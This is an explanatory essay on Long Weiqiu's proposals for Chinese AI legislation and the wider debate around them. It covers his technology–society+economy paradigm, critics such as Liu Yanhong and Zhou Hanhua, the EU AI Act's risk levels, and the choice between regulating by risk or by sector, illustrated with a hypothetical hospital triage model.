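# Long Weiqiu on what AI law in China should govern, and how

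## Who is Long Weiqiu, and what debate was he joining?

Long Weiqiu (龙卫球) is a Chinese legal scholar and a professor at the law school of Beihang University in Beijing. His main work on how China should legislate for artificial intelligence is three journal articles from around 2020. They discuss whom or what an AI law should bind, how it should decide where to be strict, and how it would change the older body of law that promotes science and technology. China had no single statute on AI when Long wrote. By June 2026, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), it had committed itself to more research and to drafting a law. Scholars still disagree about what such a law should cover, and Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic problems of AI legislation"), judged that the time was not yet fully ripe for a unified statute.

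Long came to AI law from civil law, the rules on property, contract, injury and family that govern dealings between private persons. He holds a doctorate in law and supervises doctoral students. In November 2017 he lectured in Helsinki on the making of China's civil code, and his hosts at the Finnish China Law Center (2017) introduced him as a Fulbright Scholar and dean of the Beihang law school. (Pan Weijiang is now dean, according to Beihang University's *pan weijiang* page.) China's legislature had passed only the code's opening part, the General Provisions, that March. Long wrote about it in *《民法总则》的立法意义和创新* (2017) ("The legislative significance and innovations of the General Provisions of the Civil Law"). The law school's website posted that article on the same day in December 2017 as his *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* (2017), a study of how to construct a new type of property right in data.

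Long's university and his second field, space law, probably made it easier for him to move into AI. Beihang is an aerospace and engineering university with a young law school. Beihang University's *School of Law* page dates the original department to 1997 and the school to 2002. Space law exists only because of space technology. It is listed beside civil and commercial law on *Long Weiqiu*, a faculty page from RCSSTEAP, a regional centre for space science education at Beihang.

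### The three articles and their vocabulary

Of the three articles, Long's *人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式* (2019) has the clearest publication record. In it he argues that science and technology legislation has long pursued economic growth alone, and that AI legislation should pursue social and economic aims together. The other two articles probably followed within months.

| Chinese title | English rendering | Journal | Date |
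|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式 | The "Technology–Society+Economy" Paradigm of AI Legislation | Wuhan University Journal (Philosophy and Social Science) | Online 27 December 2019 |
| 科技法迭代视角下的人工智能立法 | AI Legislation from the Perspective of a New Generation of Science and Technology Law | Probably 法商研究 (Studies in Law and Business) | Probably 2020 |
| 人工智能立法规范对象与规范策略 | The Object of Regulation and Regulatory Strategy of AI Legislation | Probably 政法论丛 (Journal of Political Science and Law) | Probably 2020 |

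The *object of regulation* (规范对象) is the thing or person to which a law attaches its duties. Road traffic law has more than one, so a legislature that wants fewer accidents can set speed limits for drivers or require roadworthiness tests for cars. With AI, the candidates include the algorithm, the data, the application, the developer who builds a system and the deployer who uses it or offers it to others. If the law binds only developers, it may not cover a hospital that carelessly uses a sound diagnostic program.

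A *regulatory strategy* (规范策略) is how legislators sort cases and decide how strictly to regulate each. For example, the driving test for a coach is harder than the test for a moped because a coach can do more damage. A legislature could likewise sort AI systems by the harm they could do, or it could write separate rules for AI in medicine, finance and driving.

*Science and technology law* (科技法) is the body of law that promotes, funds and steers research and the use of its results. When a company buys an invention from a university laboratory, for example, this law helps settle the inventor's share of the money. Someone injured by the finished product has to rely instead on product safety law or the law of civil wrongs. AI raises issues on both sides of this boundary. *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024) ("On the basic path of AI legislation") treats AI as both a specialised research activity and a technology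 that changes whatever field adopts it, and concludes that an AI statute has to do two jobs. As science and technology law, the statute should respect researchers' autonomy and remove institutional barriers. As "application law" (应用法), it should deal with what happens once the technology is in use in a particular setting.

### The 2017 plan and the rush to write

The debate Long joined owed much to the Development Plan on the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan is mostly about technology and industry, and it aims to make China one of the world's main centres of AI innovation. But it also set a timetable for law and ethics, which Weixing Shen and Yun Liu summarise in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*. By 2020 China was to have taken the first steps on ethical norms and policies for AI, and on legislation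 in related fields. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms, a policy framework, and the capacity to assess and govern the security of AI systems. A more complete version of all this was due by 2030.

The plan's wording for 2020, "legislation in related fields", could mean a rule on self-driving cars or on personal data, and did not require a general AI statute. The 2025 target went further by referring to AI laws and regulations as such, although a set of separate regulations could arguably satisfy it too. Lawyers therefore knew from the plan that AI law was coming and roughly when, but its form was still open to debate.

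Political encouragement followed on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping called for researchers to "strengthen research on legal, ethical and social issues related to AI". Delegates to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, began to propose bills. Shen and Liu list one in 2018 for a law on the development of AI, two in 2019 for laws on the administration of AI applications and on self-driving cars, and one in 2021 for a law on AI governance. Going by the titles alone, the proposers did not agree on what the law should regulate.

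None of these proposals moved quickly. The legislature passed most of them to its own legal staff or to the responsible ministries, which generally answered that AI legislation should proceed as a research project for now. In its 2020 work plan, the legislature's Standing Committee similarly called for attention to research on legal issues raised by AI, blockchain and gene editing. So when Long was writing, officials wanted studies more than draft clauses, and law professors were the obvious people to produce those studies.

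Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal studies"), describes writing on AI in criminal law as growing explosively from 2017, and suggests that the policy signal of the State Council's plan may have been the cause. Liu gives no count of articles, but the timing fits. The funding notes that Chinese journals print under an author's name are also consistent with this explanation. Zhang Shouwen (2019), in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* ("The regulation of AI industrial development by economic law"), acknowledges a key project of the National Social Science Fund from 2017. Ma Changshan (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), wrote under a special project of the same fund for interpreting the 2017 Party Congress. Liu's own article rests partly on a major grant for work on big data and the courts. State money was available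 for this kind of research, though we can't tell from the grants how much of the writing would have appeared anyway.

The articles differed a good deal on how much change AI would bring, and Ma expects more than most. He argues that the intelligent internet has merged physical and virtual space, put people to work alongside machines and given algorithms a governing role, and that existing rules can no longer cover the result. He expects a legal "revolution", with new conceptions of justice in data, code and algorithms, and a new relation between rights and duties.

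Zhang argues more calmly that economic law should encourage the AI industry's good effects and restrict or prohibit its bad ones, using instruments the state already has: development planning, taxation, finance, competition law and consumer protection. The editors who published his article were much more dramatic in their introduction to it and two companion pieces. They wrote that the public worried that people might misuse AI and might mistreat highly intelligent robots, and they thought the legal choices involved might decide humanity's future.

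### Liu Yanhong's objection

Worries like that second one exasperated Liu, a professor of law at Southeast University. She published her article in the journal 东方法学 in 2019, shortly before Long's first one. In it, she attacks the field as a whole and does not name Long.

Liu first complains that lawyers were calling things AI that were not. She cites the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which scholars had discussed as the first killing by a robot. She says the machine was ordinary automated equipment running its programmed routine, and the case differed from other industrial accidents only in how sophisticated the machinery was. If it counts as a problem of AI law, she writes, then so might an injury from a farm tractor. She also cites theft from cash machines with someone else's bank card, which one scholar had presented as a property crime of the AI era. China's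 first cash machine went into service in 1987, and criminal lawyers had argued for years over whether a machine can be deceived, a question that did not arise from AI.

She then turns to false problems. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and a number of Chinese scholars took this as a test for theories of legal personality. Liu considers it a publicity stunt and thinks the questions lawyers drew from it, such as whether dismantling Sophia would be murder, have no bearing on any law China needs.

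Liu's remaining criticism is that much writing on AI offered policy advice as if it were theory. As a doctrinal scholar, she holds that legal research should interpret the law in force and keep it a coherent system. She argues that scholars instead saw a new problem and proposed a new rule without asking how it would affect the rest of the law. Her main example is the proposal to make AI systems legal persons or even criminal defendants. She asks whether an AI system that owned a copyright could sue its developer for leaving its name off the work, and whether the developer would need its consent to change its code. She also argues that deleting a program or altering its data would not be punishment, because it is technical maintenance that repair shops do every day, and it carries no condemnation and causes no pain.

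Others shared some of this impatience. In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Approaches to evaluating AI in criminal law from the standpoint of compliance"), Yu Chong complains of a "science-fiction" criminal law preoccupied with whether robots can be offenders. Yu argues that criminal law should instead judge the conduct of the people who develop AI systems and look for human fault behind flawed data and algorithms.

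The personhood debate continued regardless. In late 2019, Shi Guanbin argued in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the civil legal personality of AI") that no principle of law forbids giving AI civil personality. He suggested that a compulsory insurance fund, modelled on a company's registered capital, could pay for the harm AI did. Liu had already objected that the money in such a fund would come from people, so the liability would still be theirs. Shi conceded that there was no urgency while existing law could cope.

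Liu Yanhong has much the stronger argument on personhood. Her case against AI legislation in general is weaker, because it depends on a very demanding definition. She borrows a list of five attributes that a truly intelligent entity should have, including awareness of its own existence and the capacity to create. Few if any systems on the market in 2019 would have qualified. But the products that Shen and Liu describe as already in use in China, such as facial recognition and automated recommendation, can invade privacy or treat people unfairly without being aware of anything. Liu Yanhong partly concedes this. She accepts that algorithmic discrimination had already appeared in many areas and would be hard to remedy, and she says that technical rules for the people who make and use AI could achieve what the imagined punishments of robots were meant to achieve. That leaves considerable room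 for a law on AI, provided that its duties fall on human beings.

Long's work is open to Liu's criticism on different grounds. The summary of his 2019 article doesn't argue for robot personhood, but it gives AI's "huge subversive potential and cognitive ability" as a reason for changing how China legislates, and Liu distrusted such large claims. His questions are also about legislative design, which a strict doctrinal scholar might class as policy. That objection is weaker against Long than against the writers on robot crime, because doctrine is used to interpret existing statutes and can't by itself settle what a new one should contain. Long and Liu disagreed mainly about how much was wrong with China's existing law. Liu held that AI had not changed the basic theory of law and that lawyers only had to apply familiar knowledge to new situations. Long thought the fault lay in the model that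 states had used for science and technology legislation for two or three hundred years.

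## Why does he think AI needs a new kind of technology law?

Long calls that older model the technology–economy paradigm (技术—经济范式). By paradigm he means the assumptions that legislators share about what a law is for. As Long describes it, they assumed that a law on science and technology should get inventions into use and make the economy grow. He writes that the model did stimulate both, but that its approach to technology was one-dimensional and no longer fits.

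Long gives two reasons. First, the legislators behind the old technology law cared too much about economic gain and neglected the social side of technology, which he thinks has led to increasingly serious risks. Second, he thinks AI has a stronger social side than any earlier technology because of its power to disrupt and its cognitive abilities. He concludes that people urgently need social rules for its use, and he singles out human value (人的价值性) as a concern.

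Under the old paradigm, the state might fund the research behind a program that sorts job applications, protect the developer's rights in it, and count the lower costs of a company that uses it as a success. That account leaves out an applicant whom the program turns down for a bad reason. Older machines also hurt bystanders, as the power loom did when it put hand weavers out of work, but the sorting program assesses people, which used to take human judgement. That is probably the link Long sees between cognitive ability and human value, though the example is not his.

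His remedy is the technology–society+economy paradigm, in which the law has a double structure, social and economic, and follows four principles. The article's abstract doesn't name the principles or give examples of old-paradigm laws. Patent law would be a natural example, since it rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly and leaves most of the invention's effects on other people to other laws.

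Long's two reasons support different conclusions. If the old law let risks build up because it aimed only to promote growth, then laws on gene editing or new chemicals need the same repair as laws on AI. Long does want something that broad, because he expects AI legislation to lead all science and technology legislation into a "new era". His point about AI's social effects would hold even if the older law had been perfectly balanced, but by itself it justifies new rules only for AI. It is also much easier to accept, because it doesn't depend on a theory about three centuries of legal history.

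### What "autonomous technology" might mean

Long lists "autonomous technology" (自主化技术) among the article's keywords, but the abstract doesn't use or define the term. In Chinese industrial policy, 自主 often describes technology that China controls and doesn't need to buy from abroad. Long's English keywords suggest he instead means technology that operates by itself, such as a program that makes a decision nobody specified in advance. Philosophers have also used "autonomous technology" for the idea that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and escapes human direction.

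Yu Chengfeng (2019), one of Long's colleagues at Beihang, makes a similar point to this last one in *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* ("Paradigm shift and legal change in the age of AI"). Yu argues that lawyers used to treat technology as a neutral tool that the law governed from outside. Now people talk, trade and work through technical systems, so the law has to operate inside those systems, which change what it can do. A statute deters people from breaking a rule by threatening punishment, whereas code can make breaking it impossible. Yu fears that large platform companies will write their own interests into code that outsiders can't inspect, and that legal principles protecting human dignity will suffer.

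Yu's article can't show what Long meant by his keyword, but it does offer a mechanism for something Long only asserts in the abstract, that AI has an unusually strong social side. Whoever writes the code is, in effect, also writing rules for everyone who has to use it.

Long and Yu draw different lessons from this. Long trusts legislation from the start. Yu doubts that any central authority should design the new legal paradigm. He expects it to grow out of disputes and court cases, and he wants technical systems to have internal checks like those that eighteenth-century constitutions built into governments. He is not entirely consistent, since he ends by urging China to concentrate the strength of the state and its elites on a new legal strategy.

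### Successive versions of science and technology law

The title of Long's companion article includes the word 迭代, "iteration", which is familiar from software, where developers release successive versions. Applied to law, the word implies that science and technology law also comes in versions and that AI legislation belongs with a new one. It isn't clear from the title how many versions Long distinguishes or how they differ. In the abstract of the 2019 article, he distinguishes only between all such law since early modern times and what should come next.

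The obvious Chinese law to test such a history against is the Science and Technology Progress Law (科学技术进步法), the country's basic statute on science and technology. The legislature passed it in 1993 and has revised it twice. Under the opening article of the 1993 version, science and technology should serve economic construction, which is close to the attitude Long criticises. In 2007 the legislature changed this to economic construction and social development, and banned research that harms the public interest, endangers health or violates ethics. In 2021 it added a national ethics committee to the statute and extended the ban to the application of technology.

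China's main statute on science and technology already had an explicit social aim in its 2007 text, twelve years before Long published his article, so the break between old and new can't be as clean as his abstract suggests. He could fairly reply, though he doesn't in the abstract, that a phrase in the opening article and a single prohibition hardly amount to a social structure when so much of the statute deals with funding, companies, institutes and researchers. The 2021 revision moved in the direction he wanted, but nothing indicates that his article influenced it. Other events could easily explain the change, including the 2018 scandal over a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos.

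### Did the old law have only one aim?

Long's claim that science and technology legislation had a single aim depends on which laws he counts. If he means only laws that promote and fund research, it is unsurprising that they mostly concern economic benefit, because China has separate laws to prevent harm from food, medicines and industrial products. If he also includes those safety laws, the claim is false.

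Even laws about research have had aims other than economic growth. When the United States put nuclear research under civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made defence the paramount objective and included public welfare and world peace among the others. A model of the eighteenth century to the present in which economic growth is the only aim leaves out much research that states funded because they wanted weapons.

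Chinese writers on economic law don't recognise the single aim either. Zhang Shouwen, who wanted economic law to restrict AI's bad effects as well as encourage its good ones, adds that regulators have to manage several tensions at once, including those between businesses and consumers, distribution and development, and preventing risks and using information. He published this in early 2019, months before Long's article, and treated managing such tensions as a normal part of economic law.

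The claim is more convincing if narrowed. In *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径* ("The ethical dimension of science and technology governance and its legalisation"), Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen (2022) describe a shift in the main concern of technology governance from "physical impact" to "value impact". An exploding boiler has a physical impact, while a program that ranks job applicants can treat some of them unfairly without physically harming anyone. On this account, the older law did have a social aim, which was to keep people safe from injury, but it lacked a way to deal with technologies that have values built into them.

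Zhao and Xie's remedy is also more specific than the one in Long's abstract. They want the law to intervene moderately, by setting up orderly procedures for ethical reflection that produce guidance with some binding force. Institutions would discuss the ethics of a new technology, several layers of rules would govern conduct, and professional and industry bodies would regulate themselves under state supervision.

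Yu's article contains some support for Long from a neighbouring field. Yu recounts how China, from the 1980s, built much of its private law by borrowing from Taiwan, Japan and Germany, closely following the needs of industrialisation. The borrowed law governed who owns tangible things and who may pledge or sell them, which suited an economy that made and exported goods. So economic need did shape Chinese legislation heavily. But this evidence concerns property and commerce over some forty years, whereas Long's claim is about science and technology law over two or three hundred.

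A version of Long's historical argument still survives these objections. In this version, one set of officials promoted technology and another dealt with the damage, and that arrangement fails with AI because the damage is hard to see and a system may be in wide use before anyone has measured the damage. Long doesn't put it this way in his abstract. He would need to show that the division of labour had failed, which is harder than showing that research laws mention growth.

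### When social and economic aims conflict

Suppose a bank finds that its lending program predicts repayment more accurately if it considers where applicants live. The bank can then make more good loans at lower rates, but it will also turn away people from poor districts who have always paid their debts. The program serves the law's economic aim at the expense of its social aim. A law with a double structure requires the regulator to consider both aims, but it also needs a way to decide which should prevail. Long's four principles may provide one, but the abstract doesn't show how.

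Other Chinese scholars have run into the same difficulty, usually in terms of development and safety. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("The AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium in Beihang's own journal, begin by arguing that an AI law should give safety and development equal weight because the two are dialectically united. This position has the same gap as the double structure, because the bank's regulator cannot get an answer from two aims of equal weight.

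Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: the EU's experience and China's path"), offer a partial rule: the law should fix a clear safety floor and let regulators balance development against safety above it. They propose this partly because they worry that officials will otherwise treat everything as a safety matter and hold industry back. If the floor includes equal treatment for borrowers, the bank must change its program however much money the program makes. Otherwise, the regulator must still weigh competing interests. The rule is useful, but it leaves open what belongs in the floor, and unfair lending isn't obviously a safety question.

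*论人工智能立法的基本路径*, the 2024 article that assigns an AI statute two jobs, gives up on a single ranking of values and accepts that they rank differently in different settings. It would have the statute set out abstract rights and duties, including some new rights, and let regulators adjust their approach by experiment. They could use regulatory sandboxes, for instance, where firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. A hospital and a bank could then balance the values differently. By giving the statute two jobs, the article also separates aims that Long combines.

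Some writers would settle the conflict through procedure. Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui (2025), in *法律如何实现动态治理* ("How can law realise dynamic governance"), criticise the European Union, the United States and Japan for using law to carry out a fixed idea of how to govern AI. They prefer dynamic governance, in which many parties keep communicating as the technology changes. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, made a compatible suggestion to the national legal newspaper *Legal Daily*, in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) ("China proposes faster legislation for the healthy development of AI: experts' suggestions"). He thinks the statute should identify the values everyone in the industry must attend to, then specify who decides which matters and by what process. In the bank's case, we would then at least know who should make the decision, though not what they should decide.

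Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trustworthiness"), argues that debate has stuck on a three-way trade-off between efficiency, safety and innovation. She proposes that the law adopt trust as its core purpose and use it to coordinate the other three. But the bank's investors and its rejected applicants may trust different programs, so the original problem remains, because someone still has to decide whose trust counts for more.

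Of these proposals, the safety floor would probably fit Long's framework best. He already treats human value as the concern that sets AI apart, so human value could serve as the floor. No economic gain would justify a use of AI that violated it, and the two aims would be weighed against each other only in uses that respected it. This would also make it less awkward to call unfair lending a safety matter. But this is a reconstruction, and Long may have had something quite different in mind. It would also need a much more exact account of human value than a phrase in an abstract.

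### The case for putting innovation first

Long had complained of too much economics in the law, but by 2024 some prominent scholars worried that China might end up with too little.

Zhou Hanhua works at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) ("A roadmap for AI legislation in China"), he observes that China has been legislating on AI from two starting points. One treats AI as a matter of science, technology and industry, and the other as a matter of managing information content, meaning what people may publish and read. Zhou thinks the second is a mistake. He argues in Marxist terms that AI is a new productive force, part of how a society makes things, while content management belongs to the superstructure of ideas and institutions that rests on production. Rules designed for one will therefore work badly when officials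 apply them to the other.

Zhou wants legislators to start from safety and development as basic principles and then work through the existing branches of law, passing, amending, repealing and reinterpreting rules as needed. He wants them to remove whatever hinders AI as well as add what helps it, and to take small, quick steps, because a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that would be hard to reverse. Like Long, he calls for a change of paradigm, though not the same one.

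Zhao Jingwu, from Long's law school, argues in *论人工智能法的多维规制体系* (2024) ("On the multidimensional regulatory system of AI law") that rules against risk can keep innovation from going in a bad direction, because they show companies which uses of a technology are illegal, but that they can't produce innovation. In the earlier example, a ban on unfair lending programs doesn't train engineers or pay for laboratories.

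Older scholarship on science and technology law supplies part of what is missing, according to Zhao. It relied on market incentives to bring forward talent, money and results. But markets also fail, he says, and innovators then lose the motive to innovate. He therefore proposes an AI technology promotion law that combines risk prevention, market incentives and a guaranteed supply of the resources that innovation needs. He thinks the law's main emphasis should shift from safe technology to promoting innovation.

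Long's framework can accommodate much of this criticism, though the replies here are not his own. One reply to Zhao is that the double structure still has an economic half. Long credits the old paradigm with real success and wants to add to it, and incentives and research funding could fit into the economic half almost unchanged. Zhao also keeps risk prevention as one of his three elements. They differ mainly about which side the law currently neglects, with five years of rule-making between their answers.

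Zhou's complaint about content management can also be answered within Long's framework, because its social dimension covers more than the control of information. The bank's program and the one that sorts job applications publish nothing, but both raise the question of how people should be treated. A legislator could agree with Zhou that AI is not mainly a content problem and still think Long was right about its social effects. Long and Zhou differ over Zhou's description of AI as a productive force, which directs attention to what AI produces. Long's central argument is that legislators have looked at technology that way for too long.

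Zhou's warning about speed and uniformity is harder to answer. Long fears that risks will accumulate without the law addressing them, while Zhou fears that legislators will make a large mistake they can't reverse. Both could be right, and which danger is greater probably varies from one use of AI to another. *中國人工智能立法* raised a similar difficulty in June 2026, objecting that people who call for early, strict and general regulation treat AI as a single thing and overlook how much systems differ in ability, setting and stage of development. Long's abstract is open to that objection because it bases the shape of the law on the character of AI in general. In Long's defence, a new paradigm doesn't require a single statute. Legislators could write social and economic aims into many separate laws, in the small steps Zhou prefers.

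Those advising on the law have since leaned towards development while keeping social aims. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), argues that the statute's goal should be to promote development and that its institutions should be human-centred. Zhi Zhenfeng, a colleague of Zhou's at the law institute, told *Legal Daily* that legislation should give encouraging innovation a prominent place, and also called for protection against algorithmic discrimination and fair treatment in employment and services. These are the sort of social aims Long wanted, but they come second to innovation. Mei Xiaying argued in late 2025 that China should wait before passing a unified statute, partly because the shift in legislative thinking was still incomplete.

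## What should an AI law govern, and should it work by risk or by sector?

Whether China passes one AI statute or many small ones, legislators must decide whom each one binds and how much it requires of them. Long devoted his article on the object of regulation and regulatory strategy to these two questions. Its title doesn't reveal his answers, and the abstract of his 2019 article addresses neither question. His technology–society+economy paradigm doesn't settle them either, because a legislator who wants the law to pursue social and economic aims together could put the duties on the company that builds a system or on the hospital that uses it, and could sort systems by risk or by field. The arguments for and against each option therefore come from other scholars and should not be attributed to Long.

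### A hospital that ranks its emergency patients

An invented case makes the options easier to compare. A hospital buys a model from a software company to rank emergency patients by urgency, using their symptoms and vital signs. The company trained the model on old hospital records, in which doctors had often missed heart attacks in women who had no chest pain. A woman having a heart attack comes in with nausea and a sore back. The model ranks her near the bottom, and she waits three hours. The nurses should have checked the ranking, but it is usually right and they have got out of the habit.

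| Object of regulation | Duty that could arise | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Test how often the model ranks seriously ill patients too low, and whether it does so more for some groups | The software company, as long as it controls the model |
| Data | Check that the diagnoses in the training records are right and that the records cover the patients the model will meet | The company for the training records, the hospital for the details it enters |
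| Application | Have a nurse or doctor review low rankings before patients are left to wait | The hospital, which runs the emergency department |
| Developer | Tell customers what the model was trained on and where it fails, and correct faults they report | The software company |
| Deployer | Try the model on local patients first, train the staff and watch the results | The hospital |

Algorithms, data and applications can't carry out duties, so a law about them still has to assign duties to someone, such as a company or a hospital. But the choice of what to govern determines when a duty applies and who must carry it out. If a hospital retrains a software company's model on its own patients' data, a duty attached to the algorithm could fall on the hospital, because it altered the algorithm. A duty attached to the developer would stay with the software company, unless the law treats anyone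 who alters a model as a developer.

No single object of regulation covers everything that went wrong, because the bad records were at the company and the nurses who stopped checking were at the hospital. If the law binds only the hospital, the hospital has to find a fault in records it has never seen. Nobody has a duty to keep the nurses alert if the law binds only the company.

Another question is who should compensate the woman. Zheng Zhifeng (2024), in *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the responsible parties and assigning liability for AI applications"), divides the parties into developers, providers and users. Zheng argues that the developer shouldn't be the first to answer for harm, partly so that victims have one place to bring a claim. What the victim must prove would depend on the AI's level of risk. With high-risk AI, the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.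 With limited-risk AI, the law would presume fault and the defendant would have to disprove it. With low-risk AI, the victim would have to prove fault.

This would help the woman greatly, because she could hardly show what went wrong inside the model. It is less clear whom she would sue. Zheng would identify the provider and the user differently for AI products and AI services, and the hospital could be a user, because it uses the software, or a provider, because it offers a service that relies on it. Still, the proposal shows that the party that must prevent an accident needn't be the party that pays first. The law could make the company test the model, make the hospital compensate the woman, and let the hospital recover the money from the company.

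### The EU's four levels of risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main model of a risk-based law. It sorts AI systems into four risk levels, which Xu Wei and Zhang Limei describe in their comparison of the EU and China.

The Act bans systems in the highest risk category, unacceptable risk. These include systems that manipulate people by subliminal or deceptive techniques, exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation, or score people on their social behaviour. The Act also restricts police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in public places. Police may use it for certain purposes with permission from a court or an independent authority, and may start without permission in an emergency.

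High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data and keep technical documentation, among other things. Limited-risk systems mainly raise a problem of transparency. For example, people may not know that they are talking to a machine, so they must be told. Everything else counts as minimal risk. Providers and deployers of these systems should make sure their staff understand AI, and may follow voluntary codes of conduct. The Act exempts systems for military, defence and national security purposes and systems built solely for scientific research, and it partly exempts free and open-source ones.

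The hospital's use is clearly high-risk, because the Act lists ranking emergency patients as a high-risk use. The software company would have to examine its training records for bias and design the model so that staff can oversee it. The hospital would have to follow the company's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model and monitor its performance. The EU therefore regulates more than one of the objects in the table. It uses the application to decide how strict to be, then gives separate duties to the developer and deployer, including duties about data.

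These duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Under the original timetable, the duties for listed high-risk uses were to start in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In December 2026, a company selling a new triage model in Europe has to meet the requirements for listed high-risk uses only if that postponement isn't in force.

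Chinese critics object most to the fixed levels. Xu and Zhang point out that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another, and that the danger changes over time. They expect driverless cars to become much safer as the technology and the roads improve, and fear that a high-risk label would then hold them back. They also worry about vague wording, and say that the ban on subliminal influence, read strictly, could cover personalised recommendations in ordinary shopping apps.

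Both points have some merit, but the Act is less rigid than they suggest. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them, and a system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. The ban on manipulation applies only where a system seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which few shopping recommendations would do.

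Ding Xiaodong (2024), a law professor at Renmin University, observes in *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk") that the Act covers two sorts of risk, those from unsafe products and those to fundamental rights, and finds a tension between them. The hospital's model, for example, might reduce deaths in the emergency department overall but still serve women worse than men. An engineer who measures safety by the average would approve it, while a lawyer concerned with equal treatment might not, and labelling the model "high risk" doesn't settle which view should prevail. Ding traces the Act's difficulties to its attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly.

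### Sorting by field instead

A sector-based law would leave the case to hospital regulators. Health officials know how emergency departments work and already have rules on medical devices and negligent treatment. They could require a trial on local patients before a hospital relies on the model, much as they would for a new treatment. Financial regulators would oversee the bank that lends by postcode, under different rules.

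Zhi Zhenfeng supports this approach for now, telling *Legal Daily* that industries differ so much that rules for each field can be more precise, while a general law might try to cover everything and end up with empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would meanwhile provide experience for a unified law later. Zhi thinks legislators need to understand how industries use AI before they can decide what a general law should regulate and how strictly. On this view, it is too early to settle Long's two questions for a general statute, but the answers would still matter for narrower laws.

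The EU's experience is at most weak evidence against Zhi's position. The Commission considered separate rules for each sector before it proposed the AI Act. Xu and Zhang attribute its choice of a single law to conditions in the EU, where different national laws would have split the common market and negotiating one law after another would have been too burdensome. China has one national legislature and doesn't face the same problem.

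It does have many regulators, though. Xu and Zhang list the market regulator, the internet regulator, the police and the ministries for industry and for science among those responsible for parts of AI. They warn that these regulators may write overlapping rules to widen their own powers, or leave difficult cases to one another. If the software company also sells its ranking model to an ambulance service and an insurer, three regulators might each investigate the same flaw, or each assume that another had done so.

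Regulating by risk and regulating by sector overlap. Instead of measuring the danger of every system, the EU's lawmakers mostly listed uses in areas such as education, employment and policing and declared them high-risk. That is a way of sorting by field. Under a sector approach, a health regulator would still have to regulate software that ranks emergency patients more strictly than software that schedules cleaners. In practice, the two strategies differ in who decides how dangerous a use is and whether that decision brings the same duties in every field.

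### Three rival Chinese answers

Ding would regulate risk in its context, by industry and by existing legal relationships, and would put the duties on whoever applies AI or on the products that contain it. The law would regulate AI systems and their providers mainly for national security and major threats to public safety, and would otherwise rely on self-regulation. Ding also treats businesses and public authorities separately, and would rely on tort law for harm caused by businesses, so that victims sue for compensation afterwards.

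In the hospital's case, this puts the duty on the party that can see the patients. It also means a company that makes a general model doesn't have to guess every use its customers might find. But the hospital can't inspect the training records, and one misranked patient is hardly a major threat to public safety. Ding's use of the word "products" partly addresses this. Product rules can reach the company if it sells its model as a medical device, but if it sells a general model that the hospital adapts, the duty falls mostly on the hospital. A public hospital also doesn't fit neatly into the category of business or public authority, so it's unclear how far the woman would have to rely on suing.

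Lin Huanmin would attach duties to AI activities. In the 2024 article *论人工智能立法的基本路径*, Lin argues that an AI statute should serve as both science and technology law and law on applications. Lin objects to managing AI by risk because regulators find it hard to assess and classify the risks, and because the approach lets damage happen. The abstract doesn't expand on the second objection, but Lin probably means that the law accepts whatever harm remains once a system has passed the checks for its level.

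Governing activities is useful when people change roles. If the hospital retrains the model, it is developing AI as well as using it, and the law can apply the duties for both activities. Lin also worries that a technology's function can become distorted once people apply it in a particular setting. The company designed the ranking to show who needs a doctor first, but a hospital might start using it to decide how many doctors to employ.

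However, "AI activities" covers nearly everything anyone does with AI, so the law still needs a way to decide where to be strict. Lin relies on new rights and regulatory sandboxes for this. A sandbox seems reasonable for a program that recommends films, but patients in an emergency department may be too ill to consent to a test, and officials would have to judge the danger before allowing it, which brings back some of the risk assessment Lin hoped to avoid.

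Lin thinks an AI statute should be only half science and technology law, whereas Long places AI legislation at the head of that field. The difference may be small in practice, because Long wants science and technology law to take on social aims, and those aims could cover much of what Lin assigns to application law.

Mei Xiaying, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, finds that AI has created two things older law did not already deal with: deep-learning algorithms, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, and the relation between humans and machines. Mei argues that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability don't yet form a coherent theory, and that regulation ultimately depends on opening the algorithm's "black box", the inner workings that even its makers can't readily explain.

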